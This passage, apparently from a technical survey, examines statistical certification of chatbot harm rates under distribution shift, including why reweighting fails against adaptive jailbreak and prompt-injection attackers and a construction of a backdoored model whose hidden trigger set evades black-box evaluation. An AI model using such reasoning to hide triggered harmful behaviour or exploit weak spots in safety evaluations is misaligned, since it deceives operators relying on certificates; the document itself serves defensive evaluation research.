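This is the dual form of CVaR. A CVaR certificate for calibration prompts also bounds the mean loss for every Q whose ratio is at most 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at β = 0.9. If a group made up a share g of calibration prompts and later makes up all the traffic, its ratio is 1/g. CVaR at 0.9 therefore bounds the mean loss for any group that made up at least 10% of calibration prompts, and the operator doesn't have to name the group in advance.

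Covering a smaller group requires a higher CVaR level. Hostile prompts are 2% of calibration in the running example, so covering entirely hostile traffic requires B = 50, or CVaR at level 0.98. That CVaR is 0.00396/0.02, or about 0.20, which is about twice the true mean loss of 0.10 on hostile prompts because the worst 2% of responses also include the harmful responses to ordinary prompts.

Some of this caution is useful because the weights in the maximum may depend on the response as well as the prompt, so the bound also covers some changes in the loss for a given prompt. Suppose hostile prompts stay at 2% of traffic, but a model update raises the harm rate on them from 10% to 40%. Harmful responses to hostile prompts become four times as common, and nothing else becomes more common, so a certificate with B = 10 still holds. Reweighting prompts could not have corrected for this update.

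### How large a shift the calibration data can cover

The calibration sample limits how large B can be. The chatbot experiment of Zollo and colleagues used 3,500 calibration prompts and allowed at most 7.5% of responses to exceed the toxicity limit. If no calibration response exceeded the limit, an exact binomial test at δ = 0.05 would give an upper bound of 0.0856% on the true share. Dividing 7.5% by this bound gives a B of about 88, the largest that a sample of this size can support. Each calibration response above the limit lowers this maximum.

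| Responses above the limit, out of 3,500 | Largest B at a 7.5% tail limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 35 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 236 | 1.0 |

With 236 such responses, the certificate holds only for the calibration distribution. Operators usually aim to refuse as little as possible, but the most permissive setting that passes calibration will usually be near this last row, which leaves no margin for a shift.

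For a sample with no response above the limit, the largest B is roughly (1 − β)n/3, so it shrinks in proportion to the share of responses allowed above the limit. If the operator lowers that share from 7.5% to 1%, the largest B for the same 3,500 prompts falls from 88 to about 12. Covering all-hostile traffic in the running example would then take about 15,000 calibration prompts with no harmful responses. Choosing among 20 candidate system prompts means splitting δ among them, which cuts the largest B at 7.5% from 88 to about 44.

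### Limits on the overall distance

A limit on the ratio has to hold for every single prompt. Other sets restrict how far Q is from P overall, so that a few prompts may become very much more common. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w(X))] ≤ ρ,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and ρ is the allowed size of the shift. With f(w) = ½(w − 1)², this is the chi-square divergence, which equals half the variance of the ratio. It is closely related to the effective sample size, which is about n/(1 + 2ρ) for large samples.

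Cauchois and colleagues prove that the worst VaR over such a set is simply a VaR of P at a higher level. The new level depends on f, ρ and β, but not on the loss distribution. For the chi-square divergence, if a share p of responses has a loss above v under P, the share under any Q in the set is at most

p + √(2ρ p(1 − p)).

(The paper gives this formula for f(w) = (w − 1)², but it fits the version with the factor ½.) The operator can apply it to the losses alone, because a shift in prompts never makes the losses diverge more than the prompts themselves. The finite-sample guarantee, like that of ordinary conformal prediction, holds on average over calibration samples. If the true shift is larger than ρ, the guarantee weakens gradually.

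The formula gives a weaker guarantee than a ratio limit when harms are rare. The shift in the running example has ρ = 0.83, which gives a bound of 8.5% on the harmful share, more than twice the 3.96% from the ratio limit. Because of the square root in the formula, the factor by which Q may multiply p grows like 1/√p as p gets smaller, whereas a ratio limit keeps the factor at B. To hold the harmful share to 1% over this set, the operator would have to show that it is at most 0.006% in calibration, which takes about 50,000 prompts with no harmful response, compared with about 3,000 for B = 10.

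Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, certify retrieval-augmented models, which look up relevant documents before they answer. Their loss measures how far the best of several generated texts departs from a reference text. To allow for shift, they limit the Hellinger distance H between the two distributions, which runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(x)q(x)),

with the sum over all prompts. They describe their result as the first such guarantee for generated text that doesn't require the loss to be monotone. Their bound rises roughly in proportion to the distance and remains informative up to about 0.2.

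For harm control, a distance limit of H = 0.2 is too small to cover the shift in the running example, which has a distance of 0.23. It is also too permissive, because it allows a harmful share of 0.396% to rise to 11.6%. The 11.6% comes from the formula q = sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − H²)), which gives the highest probability q that an event of probability p can reach within distance H.

The total variation distance, which Pournaderi used to correct for clipped weights, also gives the simplest bound here. If it is at most τ, then

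Q(L > v) ≤ P(L > v) + τ.

The mean loss also rises by at most τ, because losses lie between 0 and 1. In the running example, the hostile share increases by 0.18, so τ is 0.18 and the bound on the harmful share is 18.4%.

The next table compares the sets, each just large enough to contain the running shift. All the figures use the true calibration rate, with no allowance for sampling error.

| Set of distributions | Size needed | Worst harmful share |
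|---|---|---|
| The actual shift alone | – | 2.2% |
| Density ratio | B = 10 | 4.0% |
| Chi-square divergence | ρ = 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Hellinger distance | H = 0.23 | 14.1% |
| Total variation | τ = 0.18 | 18.4% |

The looser sets have the advantage of allowing prompts of a kind that never occurred in calibration. If a tenth of deployment prompts are in Tamil and no calibration prompt was, the ratio and the chi-square divergence are both infinite. The total variation distance is only 0.10, and the bound treats every Tamil prompt as if it drew a harmful response. The bound covers a newly invented jailbreak in the same way, as long as the jailbreak's share of traffic stays below τ.

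In 2023, Barber and collaborators used total variation to prove a general result for conformal prediction. The operator gives each calibration prompt a weight fixed before seeing the data, such as a higher weight for recent prompts. The guarantee falls by at most a weighted average of distances, one per calibration prompt. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if that prompt and the new deployment prompt swapped places. Suppose these distances are 0.01 for last month's prompts, 0.02 for those of the month before, and so on up to 0.10. Equal weights over ten months reduce the guarantee by up to 0.055. Using only the last three months reduces it by up to 0.02 but leaves a smaller sample. The operator can't compute the reduction, because the distances are unknown, but can still choose weights that probably make it small. *Theoretical Foundations of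 Conformal Prediction*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, has a section on this fixed-weight method.

Divergence sets can also be needlessly conservative because they treat all shifts alike. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes that the method of Cauchois and colleagues does not distinguish a change in prompts from a change in the outcome for a given prompt, and proposes handling the two separately to improve efficiency. This makes sense for a chatbot, because the operator can estimate the change in prompts from unscored logs and reserve worst-case assumptions for changes in the loss for a given prompt.

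### Named groups and classes of weights

If the operator can name the groups whose proportions may change, the worst case becomes much less pessimistic. The operator tests each group separately and issues a certificate only if all of them pass. If at most 1 − β of the responses in every group are above v, the same is true of any mixture of the groups, because the share in the mixture is a weighted average of the shares in the groups. The operator does not need to split δ among the groups, because a false certificate requires a group that is over the limit to pass its own test, which happens with probability at most δ.

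Suppose 70 of 3,500 calibration prompts are hostile and the operator wants a 7.5% tail limit to hold even for all-hostile traffic. With a ratio limit of 50, the sample may contain at most one response above the harm limit. With separate tests for hostile and ordinary prompts, it may contain one among the 70 hostile prompts and about 230 among the ordinary ones. However, at δ = 0.05 and a 7.5% tail limit, each group needs at least 39 scored prompts of its own, even if all its responses are harmless.

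The argument about mixtures also works for the mean loss, but it fails for CVaR. For example, at β = 0.9, a group in which every response has a loss of 0.5 has a CVaR of 0.5. So does a group in which 5% of responses have a loss of 1 and the rest have 0. In an equal mixture of the two groups, a quarter of the worst tenth of responses have a loss of 1 and the rest have 0.5, so the CVaR is 0.625. An operator who needs a CVaR limit for every mixture can find the largest share of responses above each loss level in any group, then compute CVaR from the curve these shares form. In this example that gives 0.75, which is valid but cautious.

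Groups are a special case of a more flexible set. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, start from a chosen class of functions of the prompt. Their method, which builds on earlier work by Gibbs and collaborators, filters claims out of a response so that

E[f(X)(1{L ≤ λ} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in the class,

where λ is the highest acceptable loss and α is the share of responses allowed to exceed it. If f is a density ratio w, the equation says that a share 1 − α of responses under that Q has an acceptable loss. One calibration therefore covers every covariate shift whose ratio belongs to the class. If the class consists of combinations of group labels, the guarantee holds within every named group, and the groups may overlap.

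The method replaces the single threshold with one that varies by prompt. It fits a quantile regression of the calibration scores on the chosen features. The next prompt's score is unknown, so the regression includes that prompt with a trial score. Making the guarantee an exact equality requires a small amount of randomisation. Most of the experiments concern factual errors, but Cherian and colleagues extend the theory to any loss that never rises when the filter removes more text and is zero for an empty response. They give toxic and discriminatory content as examples.

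The class has to be limited. If it contained every possible function, the guarantee would have to hold for each individual prompt, and without further assumptions only uninformative answers can achieve that. The guarantee therefore does not cover a new jailbreak whose ratio is not a combination of the chosen features.

Even when the class of shifts is limited, the filter can remove much of an answer, so Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed level vary with the prompt. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a standard conformal filter at a fixed 90% level removed nearly the whole answer. Their adaptive method lowered the level to 63% and kept almost all of it. This is reasonable for medical information if the reader sees the lower figure. For harm it would usually be a mistake, because it would weaken the guarantee for the prompts most likely to draw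 a harmful response.

### When only the maximum ratio is known

A certificate over all ratios up to B is valid but often too cautious. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without any assumption about how the ratio varies, adding a large sample of unscored deployment prompts cannot in general improve on this certificate.

In this setting, a system answers a question only when a score passes a threshold. The operator requires the system to answer at least a set share of deployment questions and to get at most a share α of its answers wrong. The first requirement stops the system from meeting the error limit by answering almost nothing.

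In the proof, the minimum share of questions answered and the error limit α are both one half. Some of the questions are divided into many small cells, arranged in pairs. In each pair, the model is wrong 75% of the time on one cell and 25% on the other. After deployment, one cell of each pair becomes 1.5 times as common and the other becomes half as common. If the easier cell of every pair grows, the system can answer 56% of questions with an error rate of about 42%. If the harder cell of every pair grows instead, the same policy has an error rate of about 56%, and no other threshold that lets the system answer at least half of the questions meets the error limit.

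Scored calibration questions show which cell in a pair is harder, and unscored deployment questions show which has grown. The operator can connect the two facts only with a scored question and an unscored one from the same pair. However large the samples are, with enough cells this almost never happens, and the two worlds produce nearly the same data. A valid procedure must not certify in the unfavourable world, so it also fails to certify at least half the time in some favourable ones. If the operator knew w exactly, enough scored data would tell the two worlds apart.

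The theorem concerns power and does not affect validity, since an operator can always issue either a correct certificate over the whole set or no certificate. Liu and colleagues prove the result only for an error limit of one half, which is far from any sensible harm limit. But the mechanism is relevant to text, where hardly any deployment prompt matches a calibration prompt. Without an assumption about which prompts behave alike, an operator can infer little about one set of prompts from scores on the other.

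Liu and colleagues restore the certificate by assuming that the ratio is constant within each of K cells, which the operator must define before seeing the data. The cells resemble the five bins in the correction of Zollo and colleagues. Across 1,024 simulated settings, a procedure given the true ratios issued certificates in 583, while the procedure with cells, which has to estimate the ratios, issued them in 8. A worst-case certificate over every ratio up to B was never available. None of the certificates in these trials was false. In one setting, the procedure given the ratios always certified with 16,384 samples in total, while the one with cells needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. Estimating the ratios may not account for the whole difference, because the two procedures also differ in other details. With about a million samples, this second procedure always certified with four cells,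 72% of the time with eight, and never with 16.

Another experiment used real questions, with calibration on SQuAD (Wikipedia articles) and deployment on NewsQA (news stories). The requirement was to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% errors. None of the 2,000 runs certified that this requirement was met. The scored test questions later showed that not certifying was probably right. At a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of the questions, and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. A simpler method that ignored uncertainty in the estimates certified Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, and the model's answers were wrong 28% of the time.

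As with the five bins, the guarantee can fail if the ratio varies within a cell. Liu and colleagues constructed such a case, and their procedure issued false certificates while its own statistics showed no sign of a problem.

### Who decides how large the set is

Every guarantee in this section depends on a number or list the operator supplies, such as B, ρ, τ, the groups or the cells. Cauchois and colleagues propose choosing ρ from the calibration data. They search for the subset of prompts, above some minimum size, on which the current threshold performs worst, and make ρ large enough to cover it. They reason that future data may well shift as much as present data already vary. Searching all subsets is infeasible with many features, so they either sample random directions in feature space or use a regression to pick the direction in which losses rise fastest.

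In the running example, this search might well find the hostile prompts and protect against traffic made up entirely of them, but it could not find a jailbreak that nobody has written yet. Cauchois and colleagues call their method well motivated but heuristic. They also give a reason not to assume that shifts will be small. When other researchers built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures, the accuracy of published models fell by 3 to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other. Chatbot prompts could shift more, because users follow no such procedure when writing them.

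An operator can avoid choosing B by reporting the largest value that the data support. For example, the operator could report that at most 7.5% of responses exceed the limit, provided that no kind of prompt becomes more than 15 times as common. A regulator or customer can examine this claim, but they still have to judge whether 15 is enough without help from the calibration data.

Deployment logs can show that a limit on the shift is too low, but they cannot prove that it is high enough. If a topic is 20 times as common in deployment as it was in calibration, a limit of 15 was too low. But a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of current traffic, and even a complete log covers only prompts that users have already sent. The limit also has to hold for future prompts, including those from attackers, who have no reason to stay within it.

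## Why no reweighting covers an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attacker observes how the deployed system behaves, then chooses prompts to obtain harmful responses. Unlike the shifts caused by new users and new topics, this shift is a reaction to the threshold the operator has just set, and better estimates of the density ratio cannot correct for it. The argument for this claim has three premises.

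1. A weighted estimate of harm uses only the losses of calibration prompts. Weights change how much each loss counts, but they cannot supply a loss for a kind of prompt that nobody scored.
2. The guarantee concerns a deployment distribution Q that does not depend on how calibration turned out. In the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues, the next prompt is independent of the calibration data.
3. An adaptive attacker chooses prompts once the system is fixed, and looks for those on which it fails.

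If the attacker finds prompts unlike any in the calibration sample, no weighting of the sample can estimate the harm they cause. Even if the sample contains every kind of attack, the guarantee can fail because the attacker chooses which kind to use after the operator has finished calibrating.

### Two models that calibration cannot tell apart

Suppose that model A never responds harmfully. Model B gives the same responses as A except on a set S of prompts, where it always responds harmfully. A calibration prompt falls in S with probability one in a million. The operator scores 40,000 calibration prompts, as many as Zollo and colleagues had in their red-team experiment. The probability that none of them is in S is

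(1 − 10⁻⁶)^40,000 ≈ 0.961.

When this happens, the two models produce identical responses and scores. The weights are also identical, because they depend only on the prompts, so any procedure must treat both models alike. If a procedure certifies A 95% of the time, then at least 95% − 3.9% = 91.1% of the time it certifies A on a sample that contains nothing from S. It therefore certifies B at least 91% of the time.

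An attacker who finds S can send only prompts from it. Every response from B is then harmful, so the certificate is false for any limit below 1, although the operator had allowed false certificates only 5% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on how the procedure uses the data, so it applies to weighted quantiles, rejection sampling and any other method. Conversely, a procedure that certifies B at most 5% of the time can certify A at most 8.9% of the time, so protecting against this attacker would mean withholding certificates from almost every safe model.

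A certificate for the calibration distribution is still correct for both models, since B responds harmfully to only one in a million prompts from it, but the claim about the attacker's prompts is false.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a similar result for estimates of harm. Let p be the probability of S in testing and q its probability in deployment. With n test prompts, any estimate of the deployment risk has an expected error of at least

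(q/4)(1 − p)ⁿ

for one of the two models. In the example this is 0.24, and a simpler argument doubles it. When the data are identical, an estimate r is wrong by r for model A and by 1 − r for model B. The two errors add up to 1, so for one of the models the expected error is at least half of 0.961, or 0.48. A blind guess of one half would be wrong by 0.5, so the 40,000 scores are worth almost nothing for this purpose.

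A larger sample helps only to a limited extent. By Srivastava's formula, the operator needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of sampling at least one from S, and the attacker may know of an even rarer set.

The weak point of the proof is that the attacker has to find S. Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each prompt based on earlier responses. If the members of S are scattered at random, this tester finds one within n tries with probability at most np, which is 4% for 40,000 tries. An attacker without inside information has no better odds per try. S is dangerous when it is easier for the attacker to find than it was for the operator. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct such a set. Anyone who holds a secret key can trigger the harmful behaviour at will, but no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs reveals it. Real attackers have more ordinary advantages.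 There are many of them, they can keep searching for months after calibration ends, and they can share what works.

### Refusing everything or certifying falsely

If the operator's weights are right, the guarantee holds under attack, but it can become vacuous. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts from S and the operator somehow knows the true density ratio, which is a million for prompts in S and zero for all others. If no calibration prompt is in S, every calibration weight is zero and the incoming prompt carries all the weight. Weighted conformal risk control assigns that prompt a loss of 1, so no threshold meets a limit below 1 and the system refuses everything.

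Exact weights do better if attacks make up only part of the traffic. Suppose 1% of deployment prompts come from S and the rest follow the calibration distribution. The ratio is then about 10,001 for prompts in S and 0.99 for the others. An attack prompt carries 20% of the total weight, which is more than any sensible harm limit, so the system refuses it. An ordinary prompt carries only 0.0025%, so the system answers it. The weights therefore separate attacks from ordinary prompts perfectly, but an operator who knew S well enough to compute them could have blocked it directly.

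In practice the operator estimates the ratio and caps it. Suppose the operator trained a classifier on logs from before the attack and capped its probabilities at 0.99, as Tibshirani and colleagues did. With equal numbers of old and new prompts, no estimated ratio can exceed 99. Even if the attack prompt gets that maximum, it carries only about 0.25% of the total weight, because the 40,000 calibration weights average about 1. All the calibration losses are zero, so the method meets a 1% limit and lets the prompt through. Model B then responds harmfully, which makes the certificate false this time.

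Confidence intervals for the ratio do not prevent this. The operator computes them from unscored deployment prompts, and if those contain no attacks, the intervals describe only the old traffic. The theorems are correct, but they assume that the true ratio lies below some bound or within some interval, and for prompts in S it is thousands of times higher.

The false certificate is worse than refusing everything, because an operator will see that a system that refuses everything is broken and will investigate. With capped weights, the system runs normally and the calibration report looks perfect.

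### When the calibration set already contains the attack

So far the attacker has relied on prompts missing from the calibration sample. Suppose instead that there are only ten types of attack, that all of them are known, and that each makes up a tenth of the calibration prompts. Nine types succeed 1% of the time and the last succeeds 40% of the time. The average is

(9 × 0.01 + 0.40) / 10 = 0.049,

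which is within a limit of 5%. An attacker who tries each type a few times will soon notice the last one and use nothing else. The harm rate is then 40%, about eight times the average.

No density ratio in this example exceeds 10, so no weight is extreme, and the calibration data has no gaps. If the operator had known the attacker would choose the last type, giving it a weight of 10 and the others a weight of zero would have produced the right answer. But the attacker decides after the operator has chosen the weights. If the operator then repairs the last type, the attacker moves to the next weakest.

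If type j has harm rate r_j and makes up a share q_j of the prompts, a weighted estimate targets the average Σ q_j r_j, while the attacker obtains the maximum of the r_j. The two agree only if the operator has put all the weight on the worst type. Certifying every group separately, as in the previous section, bounds the maximum, but this is a worst-case bound rather than a reweighting, and it covers only the types on the list.

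Attackers also benefit from luck in calibration. Suppose that all ten types have a true harm rate of 5%, and that the operator scores 20 prompts of each type and blocks every type that draws a harmful response. Each type has a 36% chance of drawing none, so three or four typically stay open. If attack prompts arrived in an equal mix fixed in advance, about 1.8% of them would draw a harmful response, because most would belong to blocked types. An attacker who finds an open type and uses only that type succeeds 5% of the time, nearly three times as often.

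This dependence breaks the proof of the weighted guarantee at a definite step. For two records, a and b, the proof used the same function q whichever of them came from deployment. If the attacker has watched a system calibrated on b, the probability of sending a depends on b and its loss. The ratio becomes w(a | b, ℓ_b), and the probability that a is the deployment prompt is

w(a | b, ℓ_b) / (w(a | b, ℓ_b) + w(b | a, ℓ_a)).

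To compute this, the operator would have to know how the attacker would have responded to calibration samples that never occurred. With n prompts instead of two, the operator would need to know one counterfactual attack for each choice of which one came from deployment.

### A threshold that changes the prompts it meets

Attackers are an extreme case of a wider problem called performative prediction. For example, when a bank changes its lending rule, it changes who receives credit and therefore who later defaults. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) applies this idea to thresholds. It seeks the most permissive threshold that keeps the risk within a limit even though deploying it shifts the data.

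Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study when such guarantees are possible. They write D(f) for the distribution that results from deploying a system f, and assume that

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where TV is the total variation distance and d measures how different two systems are. A large L means that a small change to the system causes a large change in the data. They want the guarantee to hold at equilibrium, where retraining the system on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

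If L is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite sample can guarantee this in every such environment and still give informative predictions. In harm control, the counterpart of an uninformative prediction would be a system that refuses everything. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but takes roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. The factor is 4 for L = 0.5, about 11 for L = 0.7 and 100 for L = 0.9.

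Their impossibility proof again uses two worlds that look alike. A system predicts how often some event will happen. The event happens slightly more often than predicted in one world and slightly less often in the other. For any finite sample size, the difference can be small enough that data from a single deployment look almost the same in both. But if the operator keeps retraining, the prediction rises towards 1 in the first world and falls towards 0 in the second.

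The result does not transfer directly to jailbreaks because it assumes that people respond to a given system in a fixed way, so that there is an equilibrium to reach. Someone who invents a new jailbreak changes that response, which leaves the operator worse off than in the theorem.

### Repeated attempts

A limit on the share of harmful responses does not limit the chance that a persistent attacker eventually obtains one. If attempt i succeeds with probability p_i, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

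1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, which a short program can send. Choosing the weakest type of attack greatly reduces the number needed. In the example with ten types, an attacker who uses only the weakest type needs six attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with about 60 when picking types at random.

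These figures depend on the attempts being independent. If 1% of prompts always draw a harmful response and the rest never do, sending the same prompt 300 times is usually pointless, and the attacker has to vary the wording. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many prompts a model nearly always refuses still have a small probability of drawing a useful answer. Repeating such a prompt can therefore work.

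Jones and colleagues used these small probabilities to forecast failures at scale. They measured the probabilities on a few hundred prompts, fitted a curve to the ten largest, and extrapolated to the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for an operator whose calibration sample is much smaller than a day's traffic. However, the method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they tested misuse only with attackers who do not adapt. It can forecast failures when more people try the same kinds of attack, but not when attackers learn from their failures.

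### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

A model can look safe on a fixed set of harmful requests and still fail often when an attacker tailors those requests to it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, gave an open model standard safety training and tested it on 100 harmful requests. None succeeded when sent unchanged, but the most successful automated attack obtained harmful responses to 61% of them.

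An operator who calibrated on the unchanged requests would have seen 100 losses of zero. An exact binomial test at δ = 0.05 would have put the harm rate at no more than 3%. Reweighting could not have raised the estimate, because every weighted average of zeros is zero. The model is old, but the arithmetic would be the same for a current one.

More recent results show that fixed tests can also rank defences wrongly. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two ways of training a model to behave the same whether or not its input contains an attack. One trains the model's written output, and the other trains its internal activations. They applied both to five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tested the models on fixed attacks and on an attacker trained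 separately against each defended model. Without a defence, the trained attacker succeeded almost every time.

One setting was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. Adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% and 37.0% of the time, respectively, so output training went from the stronger defence to the weaker one. The fixed and adaptive figures come from different benchmarks, so comparing them does not show exactly how much adaptation raised the success rates. Even so, an operator who saw only the fixed results might well have chosen output training.

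When Shah and colleagues tested jailbreaks, the adaptive attacker's success rate against activation training was close to zero on three of the five models. This is good evidence that training can make attacks harder, and it counts against any claim that every defence fails once an attacker adapts to it. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, because the test used one attacker with one budget, and others may search differently. A harm certificate for adaptive attackers would have to cover those searches too.

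### Guarantees under peer pressure

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested a conformal guarantee against an attacker who manipulates the social setting but leaves the question unchanged. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions. For each question, the system kept every answer whose probability was above a threshold, which was calibrated so that the right answer was kept 90% of the time. Hu and Su then showed the models an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. With that conversation added, the system kept the right answer only 74% of the time.

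The attacker could also choose which questions to attack without knowing the answers. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident, coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%. Attacking a random 10% would have lowered coverage of the attacked questions by only 14 points. Coverage over all questions fell from 90% to 86%, so an operator who watched the average would have noticed little.

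Hu and Su explain why weights cannot correct for an attacker who adapts. If the prompt is just the question, the attack changes the model's response to a given question but not which questions arrive, so every density ratio is 1 and the weighted method is identical to the unweighted one. If the prompt includes the conversation, the change counts as a covariate shift. But the attacker can rewrite the conversation after seeing any estimate the operator makes, so there is no fixed distribution from which to compute a ratio.

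The experiment supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. All the invented conversations followed one template, so the shifted distribution was fixed, and the attacker adapted only in the choice of questions. An attacker could plausibly stay ahead by rewriting the conversation, but Hu and Su did not test this. Vulnerability also varied widely between models. With thresholds calibrated on their own answers, Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. The study measured wrong answers, and harmful responses may be more or less sensitive to peer pressure.

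### Red-team prompts in the calibration set

The operator could calibrate on attacks as well as ordinary prompts. This repairs the example with two models if the red team can reach S. Suppose half of the 40,000 calibration prompts come from a red team and one in 1,000 of these falls in S. The chance that no calibration prompt falls in S is then about two in a billion, and model B will almost certainly fail calibration.

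Theory supports recalibration too. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each role that a piece of information plays when a language model calls an external tool. It notes that a new family of attacks may break the exchangeability that these thresholds rely on. Recalibrating on labelled samples from the new distribution restores the certificate.

Recalibration can leave a system much less able to act on its own. When Hu and Su recalibrated on answers given under peer pressure, coverage returned to 90%, but the looser threshold kept an average of 3.1 of the four possible answers, up from 2.4. Their system acts on its own only if a single answer remains and otherwise passes the question to a person. It acted on its own for 44.6% of questions under normal conditions, but only 3.6% after recalibration.

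Red-team prompts restore the guarantee for attacks that the red team found. Ideally, each attack type has its own certificate, so the guarantee holds whichever of those types the attacker chooses. Red-team prompts do not cover new attacks, which is why Zollo and colleagues doubt that anyone can sample from a truly adversarial distribution. Each recalibration also produces a new system for attackers to study.

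### Attackers with limited means

Real attackers have limited time, money and skill, and a guarantee may be possible if the operator can state those limits. A limit on the cost of an attack is a more natural way to state them than a cap on the density ratio. In an example by Mahrous and Di Pietro, people alter their inputs to get a favourable decision and pay a cost that grows with the square of the change. The best change is inversely proportional to the cost parameter c, so L shrinks as c grows, and a guarantee becomes possible once L is below 1.

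Loan applicants may find it hard to change their finances, but rewording a prompt takes almost no effort. That suggests L is large for chatbots, although nobody appears to have measured it. Its value also depends on how one defines the distance between two systems, so an operator could not simply look it up. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes a related approach, with guarantees that hold under strategic changes to the input, and lists chat-based interactions among the settings where such changes occur. Its theory allows for some error in the assumed model of how people behave, but the operator still has to start with one.

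A limited attacker may still succeed. Su and colleagues consider one who can reword a harmful request but can move the model's distribution over responses by at most a distance ε. They prove that this attacker finds a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − γ(1 − Φ),

where Φ grows towards 1 as ε increases, and γ measures how strongly safety training has concentrated the model in the region the attacker cannot push into harm. They call the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which is stronger than the formula. If Φ is 0.999 and γ is 1, the attacker succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. But if training has raised γ to 1,000, the bound is zero and excludes nothing. The theorem also assumes that safety training leaves the harmful responses possible, however improbable it makes them.

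Limits on an attacker are more useful when the operator enforces them than when it only assumes them. If no attack prompt succeeds more than 1% of the time and each account is allowed ten attempts, one account obtains a harmful response with probability at most 9.6%. The attacker then needs 30 accounts to return to 95%, so the protection depends on how well the operator checks who can open an account. The 1% limit must also hold for every prompt the attacker might send, which an average over calibration prompts cannot establish.

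### Prompts with tiny but nonzero probability

The weighted theorem requires Q to put no mass where P has none. Someone might argue that this always holds for text, since a user could in principle type any string. If so, every attack has a finite density ratio and the theorem applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that weighted conformal risk control remains valid even when the ratio has no upper bound.

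This satisfies the formal condition, but a tiny positive probability helps the operator no more than a probability of zero. Suppose an attack needs a particular sequence of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. If users typed tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, that sequence would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so no calibration sample will contain it. If an attacker sends only that sequence, the system refuses everything with exact weights, as in the example with S, and the certificate is false with capped weights.

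### Structure shared between attacks

The strongest objection is that the set S in the proof is arbitrary, whereas real attacks resemble one another. Many jailbreaks rely on the same few tricks, so a model that resists known jailbreaks may well resist new ones. A model that behaves perfectly on 40,000 prompts and fails completely on S may therefore be possible but very unlikely.

Some evidence supports this view. Shah and colleagues' activation training used only about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, yet on three models it also stopped nearly all attacks from an opponent trained afterwards. Hu and Su found that weaknesses carry over from one kind of task to another. They used how often each model abandoned its own answer on one task to predict how much of its coverage it would keep under peer pressure on a different task. The prediction had the right direction for 35 of 42 task pairs, with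 a moderate median rank correlation of −0.49.

Generalisation can also stop abruptly. Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector caught nearly all familiar jailbreaks but missed most of those that automated searches produced. Shared structure also helps attackers, because it lets them find S without testing prompts at random. Once a detector is part of the system, they can search for prompts that get past it.

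Shared structure among attacks is therefore a good reason to train detectors and test them on held-out attacks. Such detectors can lower the harm rate, perhaps by a large factor. To certify that reduction, the operator would have to make an assumption about how closely future attacks resemble past ones, and calibration scores from past attacks cannot verify it. Methods with guarantees for arbitrary sequences of prompts avoid this assumption by changing the threshold during deployment rather than by reweighting the calibration prompts.

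## Updating the threshold during deployment

The methods described so far fix a threshold before deployment, whereas an online method adjusts it after each response. The threshold becomes stricter after a harmful response and slightly more permissive after a harmless one. This keeps long-run average harm near a chosen limit for every sequence of prompts, including one that an attacker chooses while watching the system.

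### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the approach for predictions. Applied to harm, their method predicts a ceiling for the loss of the next response and counts a violation if the loss is higher. Ordinary conformal prediction would use roughly the 1 − α quantile of past losses as the ceiling. Adaptive conformal inference uses the 1 − a_k quantile, where the level a_k starts at α and changes after each prompt k:

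a_{k+1} = a_k + γ(α − V_k).

V_k is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a violation lowers the level by 0.018, which raises the next ceiling. Any other outcome raises the level by 0.002. These changes cancel out when one prompt in ten is a violation.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. For the four they display, a fixed level left the violation rate far from 10% for long periods, as happened with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The updated level did well for all 12.

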